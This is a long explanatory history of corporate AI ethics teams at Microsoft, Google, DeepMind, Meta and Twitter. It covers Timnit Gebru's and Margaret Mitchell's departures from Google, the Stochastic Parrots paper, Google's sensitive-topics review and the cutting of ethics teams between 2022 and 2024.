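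Microsoft's Aether committee was responsible for reviewing products. Eric Horvitz, then a director of Microsoft Research, founded it with the company's president, Brad Smith. *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, dates it to 2016, though Microsoft has also given 2017. The committee's working group on sensitive uses wrote the review criteria that Microsoft still applies. Horvitz says these reviews led the company to refuse some customers and limit what it sold to others. Aether also helped write the company's policy on contracts with the US Defense Department, according to a University of California, Berkeley case study summarised in VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice*.

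Aether could only advise, though, and Microsoft set up the Office of Responsible AI to write and enforce rules. Natasha Crampton, previously Aether's chief counsel, has led it since July 2019. CCS Insight's *Microsoft Seeks Responsible AI* places it in the company's legal and external affairs department. The office took over the sensitive-use reviews and, according to Microsoft (2021), handled more than 200 by January 2021, or roughly 11 a month. The rate was about 37 a month in the year to June 2026. In 2020 Crampton told IT Pro that the company was still piloting its internal standard and would probably not apply it everywhere until 2021. Even then, the most sensitive cases would go to Microsoft's senior leadership team for a final decision. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) describes Microsoft's 2023 layoff of a separate ethics team, which the office survived.

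**Google**'s Ethical AI team began with Mitchell and a few colleagues in late 2017. Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018, although several women had warned her that Google Brain was hostile to women and people of colour. She told MIT Technology Review that the team nearly broke up two months later, when Mitchell was about to quit. By 2020, she said, it had grown to about 12 people. Both women reported to Bengio, who reported to Dean.

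The team's make-up was unusual. Gebru and Mitchell persuaded executives to let them hire social scientists, then read about 300 applications by hand so that recruiters would not filter out particular groups, and hired two people. Gebru also credited Bengio with a hiring rate of 39% women, and said the rate for Google Research as a whole was 14%.

The team had to persuade product groups to make changes. Members noticed that Gmail's suggested replies used "he" for an engineer. One of them spoke privately with a Gmail engineer, which led to further discussions, and Google removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions. Product groups rarely assigned engineers to fix such problems, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself. The team also invented model cards in 2019, and Google's cloud division adopted them.

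The team's most expensive success was in face recognition. Amazon and Microsoft sold face recognition services for almost any purpose, including policing. With the team's help, Google limited its own service to recognising public figures and sold it only to media companies it had vetted. Google gave up revenue to competitors by doing this, so the limits are better evidence of the team's influence than a statement of principles or a published tool.

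**DeepMind**, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, had asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale, but the board's membership remained secret. In October 2017 DeepMind opened a separate, more public unit called Ethics & Society, led by Verity Harding and Sean Legassick. The unit started with about eight staff and six unpaid outside fellows, including Nick Bostrom and the economist Jeffrey Sachs, and planned to grow to about 25 staff within a year. It studied topics such as privacy, fairness and the economic effects of AI. DeepMind promised to give research grants without restrictions and not to try to influence the results of studies it commissioned. These promises protected outside researchers but did not give the unit's own staff any say over DeepMind's products.

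**Facebook** started later and under more pressure. In March 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's chief technology officer then asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had built up much of the company's applied AI work, to start a group on the social effects of its algorithms. The group called itself the Society and AI Lab until 2020, when it merged with a privacy team and became Responsible AI. In May 2018 Facebook also announced Fairness Flow, a tool that measures whether a model treats groups of users differently, but it did not require product teams to use it.

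### Protests at Google

Protests by ordinary employees led to the period's largest reversals, with little involvement from the ethics teams. In early 2018 Google staff learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Several thousand signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. Gebru, who was interviewing for her job at the time, signed another letter with more than 1,000 researchers.

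In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published seven AI Principles. It ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breached international norms, but still allowed other military work. It also set up an internal review of cloud computing deals. The principles were company policy, which Google could change at any time, and in February 2025 it dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance.

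Google employees protested again in November 2018, after the *New York Times* reported that the company had paid $90 million to a departing executive accused of sexual harassment, an accusation he denied. About 20,000 people walked out of offices around the world. Their demands included an end to forced arbitration of harassment and discrimination claims, and an employee representative on the board. A week later Google ended forced arbitration for individual claims of sexual harassment or assault, but it did not give employees a board seat.

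Gebru, two months into the job, joined the walkout. She also wrote to an internal email list about "toxic men" and the lack of senior women, which led to a meeting with Dean and a personnel officer. She and Mitchell then raised their own cases with Dean. Mitchell alleged that unfair reviews calling her uncollaborative had held back her pay and promotion. Gebru said a man with less experience had joined at a higher level. Google promoted Gebru. Dean told her that the hiring committee had not seen her whole résumé, but she doubted this explanation. Dean also let Mitchell change supervisors. In 2019 the two women and two colleagues circulated a document accusing senior managers of dismissing women's complaints as "temper tantrums".

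Google's attempt to get outside advice failed within days. On 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Critics also objected to a member who ran a drone company. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment". James soon wrote a newspaper article rejecting the charge of bigotry. The council would have had no power to block a project, so Google's critics lost little when it ended, but Google did not replace it with a stronger body.

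Later that month two organisers of the walkout alleged retaliation. Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, wrote that her manager had told her she would be demoted and lose half her staff. She said that after she complained, the company told her to take medical leave although she was not ill, and that it withdrew the demotion only after she hired a lawyer. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research programme at Google, had helped organise the protest against Maven. She had also co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University and co-written *Discriminating Systems*, published that month. She said that just after Google cancelled the council, the company told her to give up her work on AI ethics and at the institute if she wanted to stay.

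Google denied both claims of retaliation. It said that it prohibits retaliation and often reassigns staff as business needs change. Reassignment is common in large companies, and the public record does not establish what the managers intended. Stapleton and Whittaker had both left Google by the end of July 2019.

### Ethics-washing

By then critics suspected the companies of ethics-washing, which means using ethics staff or principles to improve a company's reputation without letting them constrain it. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, warned in 2018 that talk of ethics was becoming a way to escape regulation. In April 2019, after serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused industry of cultivating ethical debates to delay binding law.

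The argument could hold even if everyone on an ethics team is honest. Young and colleagues compare technology companies with tobacco companies, which for decades funded research on questions that did not threaten the industry, such as whether heredity causes cancer. Each study could be sound even though the research as a whole was misleading. Young and colleagues also cite reviews that found company-funded drug trials more often favour the funder's product, partly because companies publish selectively. The worry is that AI companies will likewise support work on how to measure bias and neglect the question of whether to build a system at all.

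*Gender Shades* can illustrate this worry. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii could respond to the paper by making their products more accurate. But a system that analyzes Black women's faces more accurately may also be more useful for watching them, and lowering the error rate does not address that objection.

The companies' main argument for employing their own experts was that insiders had early access to products and engineers. Crampton wanted ethical questions to become a routine part of development at Microsoft, as privacy and security had. An outside auditor could not have had the quiet conversation that changed Gmail's suggestions, and could test Microsoft's face-analysis system only after customers were using it.

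Gmail and the restricted face-recognition service are evidence against the claim that ethics teams were only for show. The sales Microsoft refused would be stronger evidence, but Horvitz did not say who the customers were or how many there were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company gave up large contracts or trivial ones. After leaving Google, Gebru called for more research outside companies, and for labour and whistleblower protection for researchers inside them. She did not conclude that companies should stop employing ethics researchers.

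### Which powers the teams held by the end of 2019

Researchers at FATE and on Google's Ethical AI team had considerable freedom to choose their questions. Simonite describes the Ethical AI team as more independent than Google's other responsible AI groups, which had closer ties to the company's business. Some of the team's members published papers asking AI researchers to draw on critical race theory and to question the industry's obsession with scale. At Facebook, executives set the broad topic.

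Companies differed more in how freely they let their researchers publish. Microsoft allowed *Gender Shades* to appear and then promoted it, but this is weak evidence of freedom to publish, since it is one case and the company could fix the fault within months. Gebru said that before 2020, Google's public relations and policy staff had "watered down" results by objecting to particular words and details.

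No ethics team could stop a launch on its own authority. The Office of Responsible AI came closest, because product groups had to report sensitive cases to it, but its rules were new and executives could overrule it. Google's cancelled contract with the Pentagon shows that engineers had more bargaining power than ethics teams in those years, because there were thousands of them and the company would have found them hard to replace.

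None of these companies announced any special job protection for ethics staff. Those in the United States were mostly employed at will. DeepMind's London staff had somewhat more security because British law then required a fair reason to dismiss anyone with two years' service, though closing a team could count as a fair reason. Google's Ethical AI team got what protection it had from Bengio. Gebru later said that he had shielded the team from other leaders and got into trouble for it.

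## Google, 2020 to 2021: the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

On 19 November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, told Gebru to withdraw a paper or remove its Google authors' names. By 2 December Gebru had left the company. Google says she resigned, and Gebru says Google fired her. Eleven weeks later Google dismissed Mitchell, Gebru's co-leader, in a separate dispute over company files.

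### What the paper argued

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models, programs that learn to predict words from large amounts of text. Bender had not, so they wrote a survey of existing research with Mitchell, three other Google researchers and a student of Bender's. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether language models had become too big. In 2019 Google's model BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Two years later Google's Switch-C had about 4,600 times as many parameters and 47 times as much text.

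Bender and colleagues began with the energy used to train language models, citing figures from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues. A single training run of a basic version of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. An automated search for a better translation model emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. Bender and colleagues objected above all that the environmental harm fell on people the models did not serve. People in the Maldives and Sudan suffer the floods, they wrote, but nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

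The 284-tonne estimate was far too high. In April 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, a mostly Google group that included Jeff Dean, calculated 3.2 tonnes based on how Google had actually run the search. But they also estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, had emitted about 552 tonnes, nearly twice the figure they were correcting, despite large gains in efficiency. Bender and colleagues also warned that running a model for customers might eventually use more energy than training it. Google later estimated that running models accounted for about three fifths of its machine learning energy use.

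Bender and colleagues also argued that a huge collection of web text is not a fair sample of what people think, because some groups write much more of it than others. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Women and girls made up at most 15% of Wikipedia's editors. Filtering the data could make this worse. One widely used collection excluded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex, which also removed pages that LGBTQ people had written for one another. The researchers proposed that developers collect only as much text as they could afford to document.

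Developers have instead disclosed less about their training data. OpenAI listed the main sources of GPT-3's training text in 2020 but withheld GPT-4's in 2023, and leading companies now commonly keep theirs secret. In August 2026, Gebru still argued in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* that the internet "represents hegemonic views", meaning those of dominant groups.

The warning about bias was partly right. Bender and colleagues cited evidence that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and that models like GPT-3 could produce abusive text from harmless prompts. Companies have since trained their models to avoid abuse, which is now much rarer. Subtler associations have been harder to remove. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models, including GPT-4, matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers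 of standard English. Training with human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable but had not removed this prejudice about dialect.

The argument in the paper's title has aged least well. Gebru told The Markup that Bender came up with the name. A stochastic parrot strings words together according to how probable they are, "without any reference to meaning". Bender and colleagues reasoned that language pairs form with meaning, and that a model trained only on text learns only from the form. Readers supply the meaning, because they are used to assuming that someone meant something by the words. This can be dangerous when the text is wrong. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", with nothing in the fluent translation to suggest a mistake, and the Israeli police arrested him.

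Later research has weakened the argument that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its next moves changed to fit. So training on form alone can give a program some representation of what the symbols describe, at least in a game. Bender and colleagues also doubted that ever larger models would bring language understanding any closer. Companies now also train their models on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers. These models write working software and prove new theorems, which is difficult to describe as "haphazardly stitching together" words.

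The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) holds that the phrase "stochastic parrot" described an early kind of model and that today's models are nothing like it. The forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the criticism is refuted on some readings and valid on others, and attributes the confusion to the lack of a clear definition. Mitchell (2026), in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, defends a narrow reading, that people wrongly infer intelligence from fluent language. That warning is fair, but the case for current models' abilities now rests mostly on the tasks they complete.

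### From 19 November to 3 December 2020

Most of what the public knows about these two weeks comes from Gebru. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains the full text of her message to colleagues and Dean's email to staff. She told MIT Technology Review and Simonite about other emails.

On Thursday 19 November, the day before her holiday, Gebru received a calendar invitation at about two o'clock for a 4.30 video call. Nobody would tell her what it was about. In the call, Kacholia told her to retract the paper by Friday 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru asked who had objected and what they wanted changed. As she remembers it, Kacholia said only that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable. Gebru cried during the call. She said later that she had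 given up on Google's diversity efforts to concentrate on her research, "and now you're coming for my work".

Kacholia then gave Bengio, Gebru's manager, a document listing the paper's faults. He was to read it to Gebru but not send it, and she was not to know who had written it. Bengio read it aloud on Thanksgiving Day. Gebru's notes record criticisms that the paper handled its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and a claim that Google had designed all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. The document contained no specific suggestions for edits.

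Gebru spent the rest of the holiday writing a six-page reply titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". She sent it to Kacholia on 27 November, the day of the deadline, and asked for a conversation "rather than just further orders". Kacholia emailed back on Monday 30 November, asking Gebru to confirm that she had retracted the paper or taken the names off. The email did not address the six-page reply.

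On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, after enough time to make sure her team was stable.

The second email went to Google Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list. Gebru advised her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because "it doesn't make a difference". She contrasted Bengio's 39% hiring rate for women with about 14% for "this org", and wrote that he had "zero incentive" to do so well because nobody held leaders to account. Fortune (2020) noted that the email did not make clear which part of Google the 14% covered. Gebru also described what had happened to the paper, which she called "silencing marginalized voices", and suggested looking for ways to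 put outside pressure on Google's leaders.

The next evening, while Gebru was in Austin on a road trip, a member of her team messaged to ask whether she had resigned. She found an email from Kacholia in her personal inbox. Kacholia wrote that Google would not meet Gebru's conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects" because parts of her message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google had already closed her work account. Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her.

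On Thursday 3 December, Dean wrote to the research staff that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her demands. "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google," he wrote. He also asked staff to ignore her advice and keep working on diversity programmes.

### Whether Gebru resigned

Gebru replied in tweets, reproduced in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, that she had set "simple conditions" and had said that if Google refused them, "I can work on a last date". She expected to discuss this after her holiday. Dean described the conditions more harshly, as a demand to identify everyone he and Kacholia had consulted.

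In both accounts, Gebru set conditions and said she would leave if Google rejected them, but the accounts differ on whether saying so was already a resignation. The email in which she set the conditions would help settle this, but it is not one of the two that Platformer published. Kacholia's reply shows that Google decided when the job would end. According to Vice, Bengio did not know of any resignation.

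Vice also argued that, under California law, an employer fires a worker if it ends the job immediately after the worker gives notice for a later date. The rule does not fit this case exactly, because Gebru had not named a date. But the lack of a date also weakens Google's claim that it accepted her resignation.

In practice, the reason Gebru's employment ended may matter more than whether it is called a resignation or a firing, because the law protected her complaints of discrimination but not her paper. The message Kacholia cited was partly a complaint about how Google treated women and Black employees, but an employer may discipline a manager for other things in the same message, such as telling hundreds of colleagues to abandon company programmes. No court has ruled on whether Google acted because of the discrimination complaint or because of the other things in the message.

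### Dean's reasons for rejecting the paper

Dean gave his staff two main objections. The paper had arrived too late for proper review, and it ignored relevant research.

He wrote that the paper was submitted late, because Google required two weeks for such a review and reviewers had received it one day before the conference deadline. The one-day figure appears to be correct, since Vice reported that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and had approval the next day. The disagreement is over whether this timing was unusual.

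On 7 December Google Walkout for Real Change, the staff group behind the 2018 walkout, published a detailed reply. According to VentureBeat's (2020) summary of the reply, Bengio and an expert on the subject had approved the paper, and nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it before it entered the formal system. VentureBeat dates that first approval to September. The group also published figures on how Google applied its own deadline, which showed that most approvals came just before the conference submission deadline and 41% came after it.

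If 41% of papers were approved too late, Google can't have routinely withdrawn papers for breaking the rule. The last-minute approvals are weaker evidence, because a paper that reached reviewers two weeks early might also wait until the final day for an answer. The figures came from Gebru's supporters and did not separate routine papers from sensitive ones. Google could have been stricter about papers on technology in its search engine, but Dean did not say so.

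The paper cannot have surprised Dean. In October he wrote Gebru a glowing annual review that encouraged her to work on making language models consistent with Google's AI Principles. She replied that she was drafting this paper, and he answered that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She had also told the public relations and policy staff about it. Fortune took her email to mean that she told them at least two months before the deadline, which is hard to reconcile with her first message to Bender in September. The email more likely means that those departments had the paper for two months and sent no comments.

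Dean's second objection is stronger. He wrote that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later work "showing much greater efficiencies", and raised concerns about bias without considering recent ways to reduce it. MIT Technology Review's article on the draft, *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, reported 128 references and several mentions of work on smaller models and on measuring bias. The published version also cites such work, but it relies on Strubell's estimates without explaining how newer chips and methods had reduced the environmental impact, and it discusses detecting bias much more than removing it. Patterson's recalculation suggests that Dean was right about the weakest figure in the paper.

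None of this required a retraction. Reviewers normally ask for missing references, and Bender said she was "very open" to adding more. The authors had over a month before the final version was due. According to the staff letter, they received nothing in writing and had no opportunity to revise. Dean said that the authors "were given feedback", but this consisted of a manager reading to them from a confidential document. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that the company had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference's reviewers accepted the paper nine days after Gebru left, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*.

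The published paper names only four authors. Gebru gave Black in AI as her affiliation, and Mitchell, then still at Google, appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Slides from a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (Bender, 2021), also credit the other three Google researchers, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, whose names had been removed from the paper, as Kacholia wanted.

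### Why Google did it

It is still unclear who decided that the paper had to be withdrawn. Google told Simonite that managers had not been more open about the objections because they feared Gebru would spread them around the company. That would explain why the objections were read aloud, but not why they were raised.

Many of Gebru's supporters believe that Google was protecting its business. Google had used BERT in its search engine since 2019, and search was its main source of income. One employee with experience of the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. However, several people who read the paper found it unremarkable, and it also criticised OpenAI's GPT-3. Forcing the issue was also a very bad way for Google to keep the criticism quiet, if that was its aim.

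Other staff suspected that Google's more business-minded ethics teams were in a turf war with Gebru's team and thought she was intruding on their subject. In September 2020, 40 employees met to discuss the future of language models. Two of the other ethics teams attended, but nobody had invited Gebru's.

Gebru and her managers also had a history of conflict. When she was about to become a manager herself, Bengio had to ask her, on behalf of his superiors, whether she knew "that she can get fired for things". She and another woman had warned Dean that a male researcher had been accused of sexual harassment before joining Google. After he left Google, his lawyers accused the two women of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised them to find their own. Google later told Bloomberg that it had begun investigating the man immediately after receiving reports about him. In the summer of 2020 Gebru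 criticised colleagues on a mailing list for ignoring her warning about racist output from a language model. One researcher called her behaviour "very far outside the norm" and thought it made people avoid certain subjects. Gebru says the argument was heated but useful.

Gebru said two weeks afterwards that she did not think the outcome was "just about this paper". A manager tired of her complaints could have used the paper as an opportunity to end her employment, or a manager worried about the paper could have lost patience when she resisted. Either could have treated a white man in the same position differently. Settling this would require the internal messages between Kacholia, Dean and the people they consulted, and Google has not released them.

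### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru left, Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that Google had tightened its publication review earlier that year. The company had long checked papers for trade secrets. Under the new procedure, which three employees said began in June 2020, researchers also had to consult the legal, policy and public relations departments before starting work on certain subjects. These included face analysis, the classification of people by race, gender or politics, and any study of bias in Google's own services. China, the oil industry, Covid-19 and self-driving cars were also listed. Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" were increasingly raising ethical, reputational or legal problems.

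Researchers had to consult before starting their research, so the policy affected which questions they chose as well as how they worded their answers. Fairness researchers could hardly do their jobs without working on the listed topics.

Dave and Dastin found three papers that Google had asked researchers to soften. One concerned the systems that recommend videos and other content. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide "the real challenges". A draft had warned that such systems could promote disinformation and unfair results. The published paper instead said the systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and no longer mentioned YouTube. In the second paper, the authors toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.

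Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained in a long internal email about lawyers' changes to a paper on language models, comparing the changes to "Big Brother stepping in". The paper showed that outsiders could extract personal details and copyrighted passages, including a page of a Harry Potter novel, from a language model. The review took more than 100 emails, after which the authors removed a discussion of the legal risks. *Stochastic Parrots* cites this line of research as evidence that larger models leak more of their training data.

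Three altered papers is a small number compared with the more than 200 on responsible AI that Google's researchers had published in a year, by Dean's count. But reporters could find only the cases that someone was willing to leak, and no one can count the projects that researchers decided not to propose. All three papers were published with their main technical results. The changes mostly concerned what those results meant for Google, which a regulator or journalist would have wanted to know.

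Dave and Dastin could not establish whether *Stochastic Parrots* went through this procedure, and neither Dean's email nor Gebru's mentions a review by that name.

### The dismissal of Margaret Mitchell

After Gebru left, Mitchell remained in charge of the team and openly supported her. She believed discrimination had played a part in Gebru's departure and set out to document it. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she wrote a script that searched her work email for notes she had kept about discriminatory incidents. The script set off an internal security alarm. Google had locked her out of her account by 20 January 2021 and investigated her for about a month.

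On 19 February Mitchell tweeted, "I'm fired." Google said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* that its review had confirmed "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said that Google had dismissed her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity".

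Both accounts could describe the same files. Notes on how managers treated women at Google would inevitably contain private information about other employees. Taking business documents is more serious, but Google has never described what it says Mitchell took or where she sent it. American courts sometimes protect employees who copy documents to support a discrimination complaint, but they consider how the employee got them, how many there were and who saw them. Without those facts, outsiders cannot judge whether the penalty was reasonable.

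Google would presumably have had to respond to any employee who set off that alarm. But it could choose what to do next, and Mitchell had made herself unwelcome. In January she had posted a sarcastic tweet about a meeting between Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the leaders of historically Black colleges, calling such outreach "the tokenism approach". Google dismissed her on the day it announced the end of its inquiry into Gebru's departure.

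### Protest and reorganisation

By 15 December 2020 more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition calling Gebru's treatment "unprecedented research censorship". The next day Alex Hanna, a sociologist on the Ethical AI team, sent Pichai a letter on the team's behalf. In it the team asked Google to offer Gebru her job back "at a higher level", according to Fortune (2020), and argued that ethics research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests". The team also wanted an apology, and wanted Kacholia moved to a position outside its chain of command.

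Outside the company, some academics refused to review Google's papers. The organisers of FAccT, the fairness conference that had accepted *Stochastic Parrots*, ended Google's sponsorship that year. Luke Stark, a researcher at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 grant from Google. Nine Democratic members of Congress wrote to Pichai. Mitchell had warned executives of such a backlash before Gebru left, arguing that publishing the paper would help show that Google could police itself.

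Pichai promised an investigation in December, and Google finished it in February without publishing the findings. Dean apologized to staff only for the manner of the departure, saying he was sorry that the company had not handled it "with more sensitivity". He announced that Google would assess senior executives partly on progress with diversity, hire more staff to work on employee retention, and introduce a new procedure for sensitive exits. Assessing executives on diversity partly addressed the complaint in Gebru's last email that leaders had no incentive to hire women.

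The changes to research gave the team less of what it wanted. Dean promised clearer guidance on "research goals and priorities". A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. At a staff meeting that month, research managers described a questionnaire that would sort papers by risk, so that most would need no extra review. This would make the process more predictable, one of the things Gebru had asked for, but it would not help a researcher whose paper was rated risky, because the same departments would still decide.

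In February 2021 Google moved the ethics teams in its research division, including Mitchell and Gebru's, into a new centre under Marian Croak, a Black engineering executive with long experience of internet telephony. Croak had asked Gebru for a copy of *Stochastic Parrots* the previous autumn. She also sat on the internal council that reviewed new technology, so she was more senior than Bengio. But she reported to Dean, who had rejected the paper. Google said that it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and would hire more, and it described the Ethical AI team as a small part of that effort.

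The team lost Bengio, the manager who had protected it, in the reorganisation. He resigned in April 2021 after 14 years at Google and went to Apple. David Baker, a director who had been at the company for 16 years, had already left over the treatment of Gebru. Hanna left in February 2022 with Dylan Baker, an engineer on the team, to join the research institute Gebru had founded. In a farewell post, Hanna blamed Google's treatment of people of colour. Within 15 months of the order to retract, the team had lost both its leaders, their manager and two of the people who had campaigned to bring Gebru back.

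Dean admitted in May 2021 that Google's reputation had suffered, but this did not slow the work that the paper had criticised. That month Google announced a larger role for language models in its search engine and voice assistant.

### The dismissal of Satrajit Chatterjee

A later dispute at Google followed a similar course, although it was not about ethics or diversity. In June 2021 Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie published a paper in *Nature* about a system that arranges the components of a computer chip. They reported that it could produce layouts in under six hours that were at least as good as those of human engineers. Satrajit Chatterjee, another Google researcher, wrote a rebuttal with several colleagues, arguing that older methods did as well or better.

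Google refused to let them publish it. In March 2022 the company dismissed Chatterjee, as the *New York Times* reported that May. Google said it had checked the original work thoroughly, that the rebuttal did not meet its standards, and that it had dismissed Chatterjee "with cause", without saying what the cause was. Colleagues disagreed about whether he was dismissed for his criticism or for his conduct towards the paper's lead researchers. Chatterjee sued, alleging that Google had retaliated against him for objecting to claims he believed were misleading. *Nature* attached a warning to the paper in 2023 while it examined the criticisms, then removed the warning and published an addendum in 2024.

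As with Gebru, Google judged the quality of a commercially awkward paper, its author would not accept the decision, and the company then cited the author's behaviour as a reason for ending the job. So a dispute over a paper can end this way at Google even when the paper isn't about ethics. This doesn't rule out discrimination against Gebru, because a company can treat many critics badly and some worse than others.

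Google had less control over the publication of *Stochastic Parrots* than over that of Chatterjee's rebuttal. *Stochastic Parrots* had already been submitted to a conference, and two of its authors worked at a university, where Bender had tenure. Google could remove its employees' names but could not stop publication. Google staff wrote Chatterjee's rebuttal, and the company's refusal to approve publication kept it out of the journals until copies leaked and researchers elsewhere began to test the method.

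## 2022 to 2024: teams cut or dispersed at Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and Google

The disputes at Google between 2020 and 2022 ended with individual researchers leaving. Between September 2022 and April 2024, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and Google closed, split or moved whole ethics teams, without a public dispute over a paper. Twitter dismissed almost everyone on its team. At the other three companies, most of the staff stayed but got new managers, often in product groups.

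| Team | What happened | Company's stated reason | Where the staff went | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation (about 24 people) | Closed, September 2022 | Issue-specific teams are a better use of resources | Mostly other teams at Meta | Specialist teams, such as privacy |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Cut, November 2022 | Company-wide losses | Dismissed, with at most one exception | No team |
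| Microsoft, Ethics and Society (30 people at its peak) | Cut to seven, October 2022; closed, March 2023 | Moving the work into product teams | Mostly other jobs at Microsoft; the last seven lost their team in the layoffs | Office of Responsible AI |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Broken up, November 2023 | Bringing staff closer to core products | Generative AI products and AI infrastructure | No separate team |
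| Google, Responsible Innovation (about 30 people) | Split, January 2024 | Strengthening and scaling the work | 90% to trust and safety | About three people in the compliance office |
| Google Research, responsible AI teams | Moved, April 2024 | Being closer to the models | Google DeepMind | The teams, under new leaders |

### Meta's Responsible Innovation team

Margaret Stewart, a designer and vice-president at Facebook, founded the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to advise product groups while they were still designing new features. In *Breadth & depth*, Stewart (2021) compared the team to a general practitioner, who looks at the whole patient and refers specific problems to specialists. Its members had backgrounds in fields such as anthropology, civil rights and ethics. They ran workshops, sometimes with outside experts or people a product might affect, and examined plans under ten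 headings, from privacy to environmental sustainability. Product groups came to the team for advice, and Stewart does not mention any power to stop a launch.

Zvika Krieger, who led the team until early 2022, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was involved in the decision not to let users of Facebook's dating service filter people by race (Sinclair, *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*). Some rival dating apps offered such a filter.

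Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. A spokesman said the company remained committed to the team's goals but thought the resources were better spent on "more issue-specific teams", according to the *Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Parent Meta Cuts Responsible Innovation Team*. He said most members would do similar work elsewhere at Meta, but the company did not guarantee them jobs. Six months later, Meta told Bove that most members were still at the company and worked directly with product teams.

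Taylor (2022) notes in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had said in July that teams would shrink. Krieger had also left, as had Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, whose support for the group Krieger considered particularly important. Google's Ethical AI team had similarly depended on Samy Bengio.

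### Twitter's machine-learning ethics team

Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability, which studied the company's own systems and published unflattering results. In 2021 its researchers tested the program that cropped photographs to fit users' timelines. When choosing between two faces, the program favoured women over men by 8% and white people over Black people by 4%, relative to equal treatment. Twitter largely stopped cropping pictures automatically. The team then ran what Gizmodo called a first-of-its-kind "bias bounty", a competition for outsiders to find further bias in the program. Later that year Twitter published research showing that its timeline amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of seven countries.

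Mark Riedl, who studies AI at Georgia Tech, told WIRED that any impact the team had inside Twitter was "hard to discern from the outside". The cropping decision is one visible example, though it was an easy change to make.

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022. The ethics team had expected him to disband it. According to Business Insider, six former employees told WIRED they had rushed to publish papers before the sale, and one said they knew "the runway would shut down". Chowdhury, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), said that people mistook such work for part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific. Bove said the team had more research on political bias under way that could have helped platforms avoid penalising particular viewpoints. Musk had often accused Twitter of doing this.

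On 4 November Twitter laid off about half its workforce, including Chowdhury and all or nearly all of the ethics team. Musk wrote that there was no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. He gave no separate reason for cutting the ethics staff.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

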